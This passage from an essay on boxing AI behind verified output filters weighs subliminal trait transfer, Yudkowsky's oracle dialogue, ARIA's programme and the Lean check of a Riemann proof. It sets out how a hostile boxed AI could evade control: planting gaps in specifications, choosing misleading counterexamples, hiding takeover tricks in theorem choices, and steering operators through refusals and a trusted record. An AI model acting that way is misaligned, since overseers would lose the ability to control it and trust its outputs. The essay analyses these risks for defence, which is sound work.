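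The effect usually requires the two models to have the same origin. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a model from a different family on the letter-counting teacher's answers, it didn't improve. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found that number data didn't carry preferences for cats, dogs or tigers from the model OLMo to the model Qwen. But Hu and colleagues describe two exceptions. Traits can pass between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions, or when somebody selects existing data that fit the trait. A hostile AI choosing among acceptable outputs would be doing something close to the second.

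The effect may also depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, which trains a model by adjusting a small set of added parameters. LoRA is probably not the whole explanation, because the effect grew stronger when Hu and colleagues trained without it, changing only the part of a student that converts words into numbers. The effect also appeared in models that had shown no sign of it before.

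Hu and colleagues also developed a way to find the hidden trait by searching for the written instruction that would make the original model most likely to produce the data. On number sequences from teachers that favored a particular animal, the method identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. Builders could use a test like this to screen large sets of outputs before release, but a pass wouldn't prove that nothing is hidden. None of these teachers was trying to avoid detection or send a message, so the experiments may understate what a hostile AI could do on purpose.

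Checked proofs and programs are attractive as training data because they are known to be correct. A model that learned a trait from them could later talk to people without a filter. The simplest protection is to keep a boxed AI's outputs away from anyone training another model, especially one with the same origin. This is practical when the output is the settings for a single reactor, but not when it is a proof that anyone can download.

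## Which tasks remain when free text is forbidden

The safest filters let out very little, such as a single number that the AI had no choice about, or a "yes" with the proof discarded. Each restriction also removes something a person might have wanted from the AI. Some critics therefore accept that a strict enough filter would be safe, but object that the AI could then do nothing worthwhile.

### From the Moon to a single bit

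Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents this objection as a conversation between Bob and Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that an AI able to act in the world might protect humanity from other, more dangerous AI systems, but that answers alone probably wouldn't. People could ask the oracle to write the code for such an AI, but an oracle that did this would be no easier to build safely than the AI itself. Alice's oracle therefore has to be much safer than an AI that acts in the world to be worth having.

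Alice tries to make it safer by restricting it, and Bob objects to each version:

| Alice's proposal | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| A sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for answers | Currents in the processors also produce radio waves |
| Three layers of simulation, and no information about the hardware | The AI can manipulate the human |
| No information about humans either | It may deduce a great deal from its own code |
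| Answers of only a few bits | The timing of an answer carries information too |
| Answers at a fixed time | A few bits can't do anything interesting |
| One bit, saying which of two policies would better protect the world from AI | The AI may choose the policy that helps a later hostile AI |
| Proofs of theorems chosen in advance, sent to a verifier that reports 0 or 1 and is then burned with thermite | The system might work, but it is useless |

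The last two proposals each release one bit, but Bob distrusts the first because an AI that compares two policies can give either answer, and nobody can check it. He accepts the second because an AI that has to prove a theorem can't fake a "yes" and can only withhold one. The theorems in Alice's final version are statements in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard axioms for most of mathematics.

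Alice suggests asking the AI whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She says the AI could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob replies that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rarely know exactly which theorem they need. He thinks Alice's box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but the institute's own field only perhaps a week or a month ahead, because most of its work is "thinking up the theorems, not proving them".

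So Alice proposes that the AI also suggest the theorems, perhaps with an outline of a design for a safe AI. Bob fears that the AI would hide a trick in the outline that later lets it take over. The verifier could confirm every theorem without detecting the trick, because the danger would lie in the AI's choice of theorems. Letting the AI choose them would again allow it to send a lot of information to the people who design future AI systems.

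Yudkowsky (2016), in *Safe but useless*, compares the problem to making scissors safe by wrapping the blades in foam rubber. The scissors can no longer cut paper. They might still cut clay, but that only matters if somebody can name something very useful to do by cutting clay.

Bob uses "useful" in a demanding sense. He dismisses even a great advance in mathematics as one more contribution to a big pool, because it wouldn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI. Someone who only wants a more reliable electricity grid could agree with everything Bob says and still want the box.

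### What the Riemann proof changes

AI has since answered Alice's question by proving the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This doesn't refute Bob, who never denied that an AI could prove it, and in one respect it supports him. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so the answer didn't surprise them. They wanted the ideas behind it, which a one-bit filter would have withheld.

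Extracting those ideas is slow even when the whole proof is public. By 22 November, Rubinstein's guide had grown to 265 pages and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. A mathematician who relies on the guide is also reading text that AI systems helped write.

Claude also wasn't boxed while it worked on the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an announcement in which Alpöge describes months of work with Claude. Alpöge supplied the starting idea and was "in awe" of suggestions Claude then made. Alice had given up this kind of exchange. A filter could have released the finished proof, but nobody knows whether Claude and Alpöge would have found it if they couldn't talk to each other.

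The proof makes Alice's prediction about mathematics much more credible. But as proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove, as Bob argued about his own field.

Checkable tasks may matter more than the scissors comparison implies. Yudkowsky, whose reaction to the proof Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. If he is right, some checkable tasks are among the most consequential, but they aren't necessarily safe. A filter could correctly certify that a new component makes an AI faster, and the faster AI might be more dangerous.

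Williams raises the opposite possibility, that this kind of skill doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects, so AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. We would then lose little by using a filter, because it would rule out tasks that AI does badly anyway. The persuasion experiments are evidence against this, because changing somebody's mind, like planning a wedding, has no formal specification, and AI already does it better than champion debaters.

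### Making the AI prove a "no"

The 2022 post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* argues that one-bit answers could be useful even by Bob's standard. A pivotal act is one that prevents anybody else from building a dangerous AI. The simpler of the post's two oracles is Alice's, applied to any problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check quickly. Like Christiano's one-bit filter, it can't confirm a "no".

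The other oracle uses an interactive proof, in which the checker questions the AI and makes random choices that the AI can't see. Suppose a colour-blind checker holds two balls, and the AI claims they are different colours. The checker hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls are the same colour, the AI can only guess, and its chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

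Computer scientists have proved that a fast checker can use this method on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in generalised versions of many board games. The main advantage for boxing is that the AI can now prove that the answer to a question is no.

Interactive proofs fix a weak point in Christiano's plan to extract a solution digit by digit. In the earlier example, genies that preferred the solution 10110 could falsely report that no four-digit solution existed. If they had to prove that claim interactively, they would almost certainly fail. They could still refuse to answer, but a refusal would convey only one bit if the filter ran the entire search itself and showed the operators either the finished solution or nothing.

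A commenter doubted that any of this would help with a pivotal act, because a "yes" to a question about nanotechnology would show only that a suitable design exists, and finding it might still be extremely hard. The reply was that this is true of the simpler oracle, but that repeated questions to the interactive oracle can extract the whole design.

The reply is right in principle, but the AI might not be able to do the computation. In the standard protocol for proving that no solution exists, the AI has to add up a quantity over every possible candidate. A design of only 70 bits has 2⁷⁰ candidates, and any useful machine would take far more than 70 bits to describe, so the AI would need a shortcut for the particular problem. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* acknowledges that how much work the AI would have to do is unknown and might make the approach useless.

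The post's own list of applications also supports much of Bob's case. The tasks that people can already specify probably wouldn't be pivotal, and nobody yet knows how to specify the ones that might be. The post rates proving theorems, designing software to a specification and breaking codes as clearly possible but probably not pivotal. Nanotechnology would clearly be pivotal, but the post's author didn't feel qualified to judge how hard it would be to specify. Searching for AI designs that people can understand might also be pivotal, but first somebody has to define mathematically what makes a design understandable.

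The AI could also refuse some questions to steer its operators towards other questions, and eventually towards a plan of its own. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* calls this a potentially fatal problem. The operators could decide in advance what to ask after each possible reply, but they would already need most of a plan for saving the world to do so.

### Which tasks a specification can capture

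For more ordinary work, how much a filter limits an AI's usefulness depends on whether people can state in advance the requirements a good answer must meet, and whether the answer is useful even if nobody reads it.

| Task | What a specification can capture | What or who uses the output |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Everything except the value of the ideas | A checker, then mathematicians |
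| Writing an encryption library | Nearly all of the required behaviour | Computers |
| Controlling a reactor or balancing a grid | Safety limits and costs, if the world model is good | Machines |
| Planning a supply chain or a clinical trial | Costs, capacities and deadlines, but not every human interest | Managers and doctors |
| Modelling an epidemic | Mostly whether the model is consistent | Scientists and governments |
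| Advice, strategy and conversation | Very little | The person being advised |

Controllers may be better work for a boxed AI than famous theorems, because people often want to read a proof but nobody has to read a controller's output. A proof of a stated theorem still has the most exact specification, while a controller's is less certain because it depends on a world model.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for electricity grids, supply chains and research processes, and more generally for areas with solid science and no dominant chaotic behaviour. The world model can include human behaviour if that behaviour averages out. If a million homes each have an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of boiling a kettle at a given moment, the number of kettles in use will almost always be between 9,700 and 10,300. The homes don't act independently at half-time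 in a televised football match, when many people boil kettles at once, but engineers know about this and can add it to the model.

Advice to one person has no such average, and it works only by changing what that person believes or decides. A filter that let through free-text advice would therefore leave the human channel open. It follows that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, as Ammann concedes. This is a large concession, because most people use AI through chatbots.

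In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), Sarma and Hay made a similar distinction for a different reason. They thought programs for manipulating equations were better models for a safe oracle than systems that answer questions in ordinary language, because engineers had built those systems in too many different ways to analyse rigorously. They also warned that a larger AI might exploit flaws in a narrow oracle to manipulate its user, for instance with answers that are difficult to verify.

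People can sometimes make a task easier to specify by asking for less. Nobody can write a formula that identifies every DNA sequence that is safe for humans, but Omohundro, replying under Ammann's post, explained that his proposal with Tegmark did not require such a formula. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the filter would only have to ensure that a synthesis machine made nothing else. But nobody could make a useful new sequence until the board had approved it.

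Omohundro went further and argued that an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns only solutions with proofs could solve any problem humans want solved as well as a freer AI could. This is too strong, because a family that wants a eulogy can't formally specify what would make it good, and Bob's colleagues couldn't state most of their problems as theorems. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work has solutions that people can prove both correct and unique, but nobody supplied an estimate. Requiring uniqueness would exclude much of the table, including most software, so the answer depends heavily on how much freedom the operators will give the AI to choose among correct solutions.

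### Feasible in closed domains, important in open ones

In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates discuss well-understood closed domains, which exclude natural language, when arguing that the approach is feasible, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when arguing that it is important. He admitted that the two claims often come from different people. He had already said in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that he quite likes formal verification but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

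The complaint is fair against anyone who promises that verification will make general AI systems safe, but Ammann promises less. In Ammann's proposal, the general AI stays in its box and works on one narrow problem at a time, and the process is repeated to cover many fields. This answer is coherent, but it works only if the owners of a general AI agree not to use it in any other way. A company that kept its AI behind a filter would have nothing to sell to customers who want to talk to an AI, and those customers could go to its competitors.

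In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that the approach is feasible even in some closed domains. Today's drones don't come with proofs that they can't cause harm, and DNA synthesis machines don't come with proofs that nobody can use them to make smallpox. Dickson argues that such proofs would be worth so much money that somebody would already have produced them if they were remotely practical.

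That argument was stronger when people had to write the proofs by hand. Verified software remained rare largely because it took so much skilled labour, and AI is now removing that need. But Dickson, as Ammann quotes him, had already conceded that AI would help with proofs, and said that many of the hardest problems come earlier, in modelling and specification. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof are not evidence against his view, because experts had already written and vetted the statement to be proved.

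### What ARIA's programme chose to build

Hatfield-Dodds also called the approach "vaporware". A participant replied that it was too early to judge, because ARIA and others were funding projects that should serve as tests. ARIA's programme has changed direction twice since then.

The economic aim of the original 2024 thesis was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in business and safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Successful demonstrations would then help build the consensus on verified filters.

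In November 2025 the programme stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway, so the programme would instead build better tools for them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect open-internet connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

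Ammann's thesis of May 2026 completes the programme's shift to tools and cybersecurity. Applications in grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials are still planned, with potential benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, but they are to follow as the tools mature. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, since timely international agreement on verified filters looks less likely.

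None of this shows that filters are useless. ARIA ended the machine-learning work because AI was progressing quickly, and Dalrymple chose software partly because it produces results sooner. But software also has the most complete specifications, so starting there is what one would expect if physical systems are harder to specify. The doubt about international agreement is a more serious problem for filters, because a filter restrains only the AI systems whose owners install it.

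The firewall also has a different purpose from a verified filter, since it protects a power station from any attacker, including an unboxed AI, but doesn't confine the AI that helped to write it. It may be the best available answer to Yudkowsky's challenge to name something very useful that blunt scissors can do. One commenter on Ammann's post thought that better software security would be great but wasn't really an AI safety agenda. Another replied that AI companies can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models, which makes computer security part of AI safety.

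Some evidence already shows that verified software withstands attack. In an earlier American military research programme, verified components survived when testers mounted sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. There is no comparable evidence yet for an AI-designed controller running a national grid. ARIA's programme ends in 2027, and Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after that.

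## Whether persuasion moves to the specification writers

A verified filter works only for tasks that people can specify, and it relies on the specifications they write. If an AI can influence those people to write a specification that allows a harmful output, the filter will accept a proof for that output and release it. The AI may then not need to persuade anyone to open its box.

The relocation argument holds that a filter moves persuasion instead of removing it. It has four premises:

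1. A verified filter enforces only what the specification and the world model contain.
2. People write and approve both.
3. AI helps these people, so they read what it writes.
4. An AI that is good at persuasion can get them to approve a specification that accepts outputs they would have refused.

A specification writer is in some ways easier to persuade than a human gatekeeper. A gatekeeper can win an AI-box game by refusing everything, but a writer who rejects every draft never finishes the specification. The AI also doesn't have to ask for anything that sounds like release. It might suggest that a temperature limit is slightly too strict, and a writer who agrees will think the specification has improved.

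The specification writer also has some advantages over a gatekeeper. The writer doesn't have to answer the AI within two hours. Colleagues may find a bad clause before the filter goes into use, whereas a gatekeeper who gives in can open the box at once.

### AI assistants in ARIA's plans

Both versions of ARIA's programme thesis give AI a large part in writing specifications. Dalrymple expected AI "copilots" of roughly human ability to help develop the models under expert supervision, with tools that experts who aren't mathematicians could use. The human teams would then audit the models. An engineer who can't read the formulas has to rely on someone else's explanation, and the copilot would be the easiest one to ask.

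Ammann's 2026 thesis proposes more help of this kind. The tools would let people and AI draft specifications together, help people articulate their goals, direct auditors' attention to where it is most needed, and show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A small team could then oversee a much larger number of AI agents. An auditor without such tools might miss a great deal. But if an AI chooses what the tools show, each tool is a human channel, because directing attention to one clause directs it away from the others.

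Neither thesis has the boxed AI draft specifications. But Dalrymple's plan adapts powerful general models both to draft specifications and to search for proofs, so the drafting assistant and the boxed AI could be versions of the same model.

Specification writers do a larger share of the work as proofs become easier to produce. In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) recalls that the engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. Langley notes that, at least in theory, once a statement is correct, only the existence of its proof matters.

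### Accidental gaps and deliberate ones

The specification for the chemical reactor already has an accidental gap. Its writers limited the size of the deviation but forgot about wear on the equipment, so it accepts the controller with k = 1.9.

An AI assistant could also create a gap on purpose. Suppose disturbances really reach one degree, but the assistant gets the engineers to accept a world model in which disturbances never exceed half a degree. The filter then accepts every k from 0.2 to 2.0, and all the proofs are valid. If the boxed AI offers k = 0.2, the reactor can go 5.5 degrees off target within a minute, and a steady disturbance can eventually push it almost ten degrees off.

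The assistant could get the wrong number past the engineers in several ways:

- **Drafting.** It puts half a degree in the first draft, among hundreds of other numbers, and nobody changes it.
- **Explaining.** It tells the engineers that the figure comes from a full year of measurements. That is true, but the plant has since changed its supplier of ingredients.
- **Choosing counterexamples.** The engineers ask for difficult days from the plant's records to test the model. The assistant picks days on which the disturbance stayed just under half a degree.

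The assistant can explain and choose counterexamples without saying anything false, so checking its facts wouldn't expose an attempt to persuade the engineers. A fixed rule would work better, such as always testing the model on the ten days with the largest disturbances, because it would leave the assistant nothing to choose.

Once the specification is finished, an accidental gap in it looks the same as a deliberate one and is just as useful to a hostile boxed AI, which can search the accepted outputs for one that does harm. The AI would need to influence the writers only if they hadn't already left a useful gap, so protecting the writers from persuasion solves only part of the problem.

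### The check of the Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good test of how much people have to read when an AI has written nearly everything. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the code has about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. A prose version that Alpöge drafted with Claude was more than 250,000 pages long, and he wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. No person had read the whole proof when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it.

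They relied on four questions from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on his blog Xena eight days before the release. Buzzard wrote them for anyone who wants to know what a Lean check establishes, particularly when an AI wrote the code. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) describes how the communities answered each one.

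| Buzzard's question | How the communities answered it | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | They used a definition that experts had already vetted | Human judgement |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof | Computers |
| Does the code prove exactly that statement? | Two programs compared the theorem with the definition | Computers |
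| Is the proof valid? | Several independent checkers accepted it | Computers |

Buzzard illustrates the question about meaning with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, because no sound checker will accept a proof of a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because a checker will accept its proof.

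Compiling can be a practical obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean that proved the real Fermat theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims until he had seen the code compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Comparing the statements guards against an AI redefining a term or adding an axiom somewhere in millions of lines of code, which could keep the final theorem from meaning what it appears to mean. The communities therefore wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Two programs confirmed that the released theorem matched the statement in that file.

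Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records checking times for the full proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes. The checker con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and nanoda took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80. A third, lean4lean, checked all 175,187 modules one at a time and finished the same evening. Rubinstein ran six checkers on the 76,000-line version, and all six accepted it after five hours. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that Lean's developers recommend using several checkers.

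AI also helped with the checking. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, and according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof that con-leche can't accept a false proof, with Breitner supervising closely. Tegmark and Omohundro would have ruled out this use of AI, but it leaves little room for persuasion because nobody has to take Claude's word for the result. Anyone with a large enough computer can download the files and repeat the check in minutes, and checkers that other people wrote give the same result.

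### The lines that people had to read

*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the release, shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 support it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts nineteen lines of statement, or twenty-four with the list of axioms. The statement includes Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis: every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the negative even numbers, with the point s = 1 excluded.

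That definition is much older than the proof, so, as KIberblick points out, Alpöge couldn't word the statement to suit his proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the definition.

Even this one line needed a correction. The zeta function goes to infinity at s = 1 and has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, and as a side effect Mathlib's zeta function equals about −0.977 at s = 1. When Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, it didn't exclude s = 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the accidental value had been 0, s = 1 would have been a counterexample, and the formal hypothesis would have been false even if Riemann's is true. The value can be proved nonzero in Lean, so the exclusion makes no difference. But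 the statement was written by experts, and they needed other readers to notice the question.

The release proves five theorems, and only the first uses Mathlib's definition. The second is the release's own restatement of the first, and Lean confirms that the two are equivalent. The other three concern Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta, and their statements first appeared in the release. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so comparing the proof with these three statements establishes only that it proves what the release states.

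Two of the new statements cover zeros whose real part lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the range included 0, the statements would be false, because some of these functions have zeros there. Narrowing the range to between 0.1 and 0.9 would be worse, because the theorems would then be weaker than the hypothesis they are supposed to express, and every checker would still accept the proofs.

Rubinstein published an explanation of why these lines express the generalised hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland removed clauses one at a time and used Lean to prove what each had excluded. It also found that identical text doesn't guarantee the same meaning. The original proof and the shortened one use different versions of Mathlib, and Sutherland found that some of the lower-level definitions had changed. He said that nobody had formally checked whether the two versions were equivalent.

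Sutherland also tested the main statement without relying on anyone's reading of the zeta function. He combined the proof with an independent formal proof of a criterion that Guy Robin published in 1984. Together they prove a theorem about ordinary arithmetic, that for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of its divisors is less than about 1.78 × n × ln ln n. Understanding this theorem takes far fewer definitions than understanding the main statement. If Mathlib's statement had been much too weak, the theorem would probably not have followed from it.

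Important statements are usually longer than this one. Buzzard reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most difficult of these definitions. He considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

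That is good evidence against an accidental error, because a garbled statement is often false and so has no proof. It is much weaker evidence against sabotage by a hostile AI, which could choose an error that makes the statement easier to prove. A power grid's world model will probably look more like the 5,600 lines than the twenty.

### How often formal statements are wrong

Researchers call a formal statement faithful if it means the same as the text it translates. Many are not. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in a widely used set of competition problems. In a more careful effort, described in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people wrote and reviewed formal versions of 50 theorems from a leading journal, and AI audits then found mistakes in 11. Formal Conjectures, a public collection of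 3,604 statements, has had 511 corrections.

Sometimes people formalise something other than the main result. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard notes that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed the proof checker could easily assume so.

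The most serious errors for a verified filter are in statements that have valid proofs. *FormalEvolve* (2026) audited 161 statements that an AI had translated and then proved. Of these, 33, or about a fifth, were vacuous, concerned the wrong object or were otherwise broken. A vacuous statement has conditions that can never hold, so it is true whatever its conclusion. Moon and Varshney's empty safety condition passed its check for a similar reason.

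*Fyan* (2026) gives an example about two permutations (rearrangements of a set). The textbook exercise assumes that no element is moved by both, but the formal version requires that every element be moved by exactly one of them. The exercise also assumes that doing one permutation after the other leaves everything in place, so they must move the same elements. No pair of permutations can meet both conditions, so the formal theorem doesn't apply to any. A benchmark had labelled it faithful. Under a stricter standard, *Fyan* rejected 56 statements with this label. Its own automatic audit had caught only 29 of them.

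Translation software can also misrepresent what someone wrote by correcting it. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The step didn't compile as written, so the software revised it until it did, silently correcting the mistake despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. An engineer with a confused requirement could likewise receive a clear specification of something other than what they meant.

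Reviewers miss some of these errors. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a two-stage review missed about one in six of the errors that people had confirmed, and a majority of human reviewers accepted at least three statements that Lean showed to be unfaithful.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses a test that finds wrong formal statements without a reviewer. If a problem has one right answer but Lean accepts proofs for two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. The test flagged 225 statements, 6.1% of the total. Two judges read them and agreed that 187 were unfaithful and 17 were faithful. When told that two answers had passed and asked why, both judges changed their minds about all 17. The right counterexample can therefore make an overlooked error obvious, which gives considerable power to whoever picks the counterexamples.

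These figures don't provide an error rate for safety specifications. Most come from translating mathematics that already had an exact meaning, which "the reactor must be safe" doesn't have. On the other hand, engineers might spend months on one specification, while benchmark builders have to produce hundreds. As far as anyone knows, all the errors were accidental, but they are common enough that a deliberate one wouldn't look suspicious.

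Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but people can often settle an ambiguity by asking the writer what they meant. They also show that the Lean proof for OpenAI's announced result on the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't match its written proof. A filter can tolerate that kind of mismatch because any valid proof will do, as long as it proves the right statement.

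### Proofs about models

Unlike a statement about the zeta function, a specification for a reactor needs a world model, and Andrew Dickson's main criticism of Guaranteed Safe AI concerns such models. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his argument that guarantees will at best apply to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but no proof that it would land, or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software from running.

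Dickson adds that a guarantee about the world would require detailed data on its starting conditions and might hold only for short periods. He would find the claims much more reasonable if advocates promised rough estimates of failure rates instead of proofs that failure is impossible.

Guaranteed Safe AI allows guarantees that only limit the probability of failure. Ammann adds that a conservative model doesn't need complete starting data and can leave out a lot of detail. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot learned in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and it beat most human players. Ammann concedes that this simplification had no certified limit on its error. The broader reply is that any plan for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world, and Guaranteed Safe AI at least makes them explicit so that people can audit them.

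This is a reasonable defence of the approach, but it gives the specification writers more to defend. Experts could compare Mathlib's definition with more than a century of work on the same hypothesis. The claim that disturbances stay below half a degree can only be checked by measuring them at the plant. Engineers who do this can correct the assistant's figure, and a monitor on the running reactor would detect the first disturbance of 0.8 degrees. Omissions are harder to detect. If the assistant persuades the engineers to leave a toxic by-product out of the model, the monitor has no prediction about it to test. Dickson's criticism therefore makes the relocation argument stronger for physical systems than for mathematics or software.

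### What protects the specification writers

A short specification weakens the premise that an AI can get people to approve something they would have refused. It is hard to hide a bad clause in twenty lines, and readers can test each line separately. Designers can often keep a specification short by asking less of the AI, as the reactor's engineers did when they allowed it to choose only one number. But a world model for a national grid can't be nearly as short.

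Publishing the specification weakens the same premise, because the AI would have to mislead readers it has never talked to. If each reviewer independently missed one error in six, three reviewers would all miss the same error once in 216 times. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same things, and they would be even less independent if they all asked one AI to explain the formulas. Expert reviewers also missed mistakes in 11 of the 50 journal theorems.

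Fixing the specification before the boxed AI starts work prevents the AI from adapting it to an output it has already found. Claude worked on the proof after Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis was written, so the premise that AI helps the specification writers fails in that case. This order gives less protection if the same AI, or a copy of it, helped draft the specification, since it could have left a gap to use later. Specifications are also hard to keep fixed. Under Ammann's thesis, teams of people and AI would refine them as they learn more, and operators may want changes once a system is in use.

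The most direct answer to the relocation argument is for people to write the specification without the boxed AI, either alone or with a weaker or unrelated assistant. The argument assumes that the writers read what the boxed AI writes, and here they would not. A weaker assistant would also be less able to steer its users, but it would probably leave more accidental gaps for the boxed AI to exploit, since *Efficient Proof Generation* found that stronger translation models produce fewer unfaithful statements.

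One compromise is to let a strong AI attack the specification but not draft it. The engineers could ask it for outputs that the filter would accept but they would hate. It might conceal the worst ones, but any real counterexample it gave them would be useful, whatever its motives. The AI audits of the journal theorems found mistakes this way. To keep the channel narrow, the AI could send only numbers, such as a value of k and a series of disturbances, and a simulator could show the engineers what happens.

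Even with these measures, the filter enforces only the written specification, and people still have to approve that specification. Some of the choices they approve aren't technical. A specification for a power grid has to settle how much risk of a blackout is acceptable, and no library contains a vetted answer. Ammann's thesis proposes that diverse groups of stakeholders deliberate over such choices, which would make the choices more legitimate. It would also turn ordinary members of the public into specification writers, the kind of people whose opinions AI shifted in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. A boxed AI could join that debate only if somebody passed on its arguments, but unboxed AI systems could join it freely, and a verified filter would not restrain them.

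## Whether persuasion moves to the operators

Once the specification is finished, other people, the operators, run the system, choose its tasks and act on its outputs. They can also change or bypass the filter. In a small laboratory one person might do all of this, while a power company would probably divide the work among departments.

| Operator's job | What they see from the AI | What they can decide | What the filter limits |
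|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | How well earlier outputs worked | What the AI works on next | What they see |
| Reading or installing outputs | A number, a proof or some code | Whether and where to use it | What they see |
| Dealing with refusals | Only that no output came | Whether to retry, give up or ask for a looser rule | What they see, to one bit per request |
| Changing the specification | Results, and colleagues' reports of them | What the filter accepts from now on | Very little, since it enforces whatever they write |
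| Running the AI without the filter | Anything, once the filter is off | Whether there is a filter at all | Nothing |

The filter limits what most of these people see, but not what they decide. An engineer who receives a controller certified for one reactor can install it in another, where the world model is wrong. Job titles are also a poor guide to who counts as an operator, since Yudkowsky's night janitor with a cellphone would count as one if the computer room were left unlocked.

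A filter that releases only numbers or stripped-down code mostly prevents the AI from persuading operators with words. But operators also see what the outputs do, and if the controllers work well, they will come to trust the AI even though it has never written them a sentence. This influence by results is harder to block, because good results are the reason for running the AI. Counting bits doesn't help much either. The choice of k conveys at most 7.3 bits, but a manager can come to trust the AI by watching a reactor run smoothly for a year, without decoding any message.

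### A good record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how an adviser's record affects its influence. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure the adviser's influence.

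When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. In the first experiment, an AI with a perfect record could persuade people of a false answer in the fifth conversation, although only 24 participants were in this situation. A good record helped an AI more than it helped a human adviser.

Some participants saw only a line stating which answer the AI favoured. Conversations were more persuasive overall, but a good record didn't add significantly more to their persuasiveness than to the bare line's. A filter that removes all the prose may therefore leave the effect of a good record in place.

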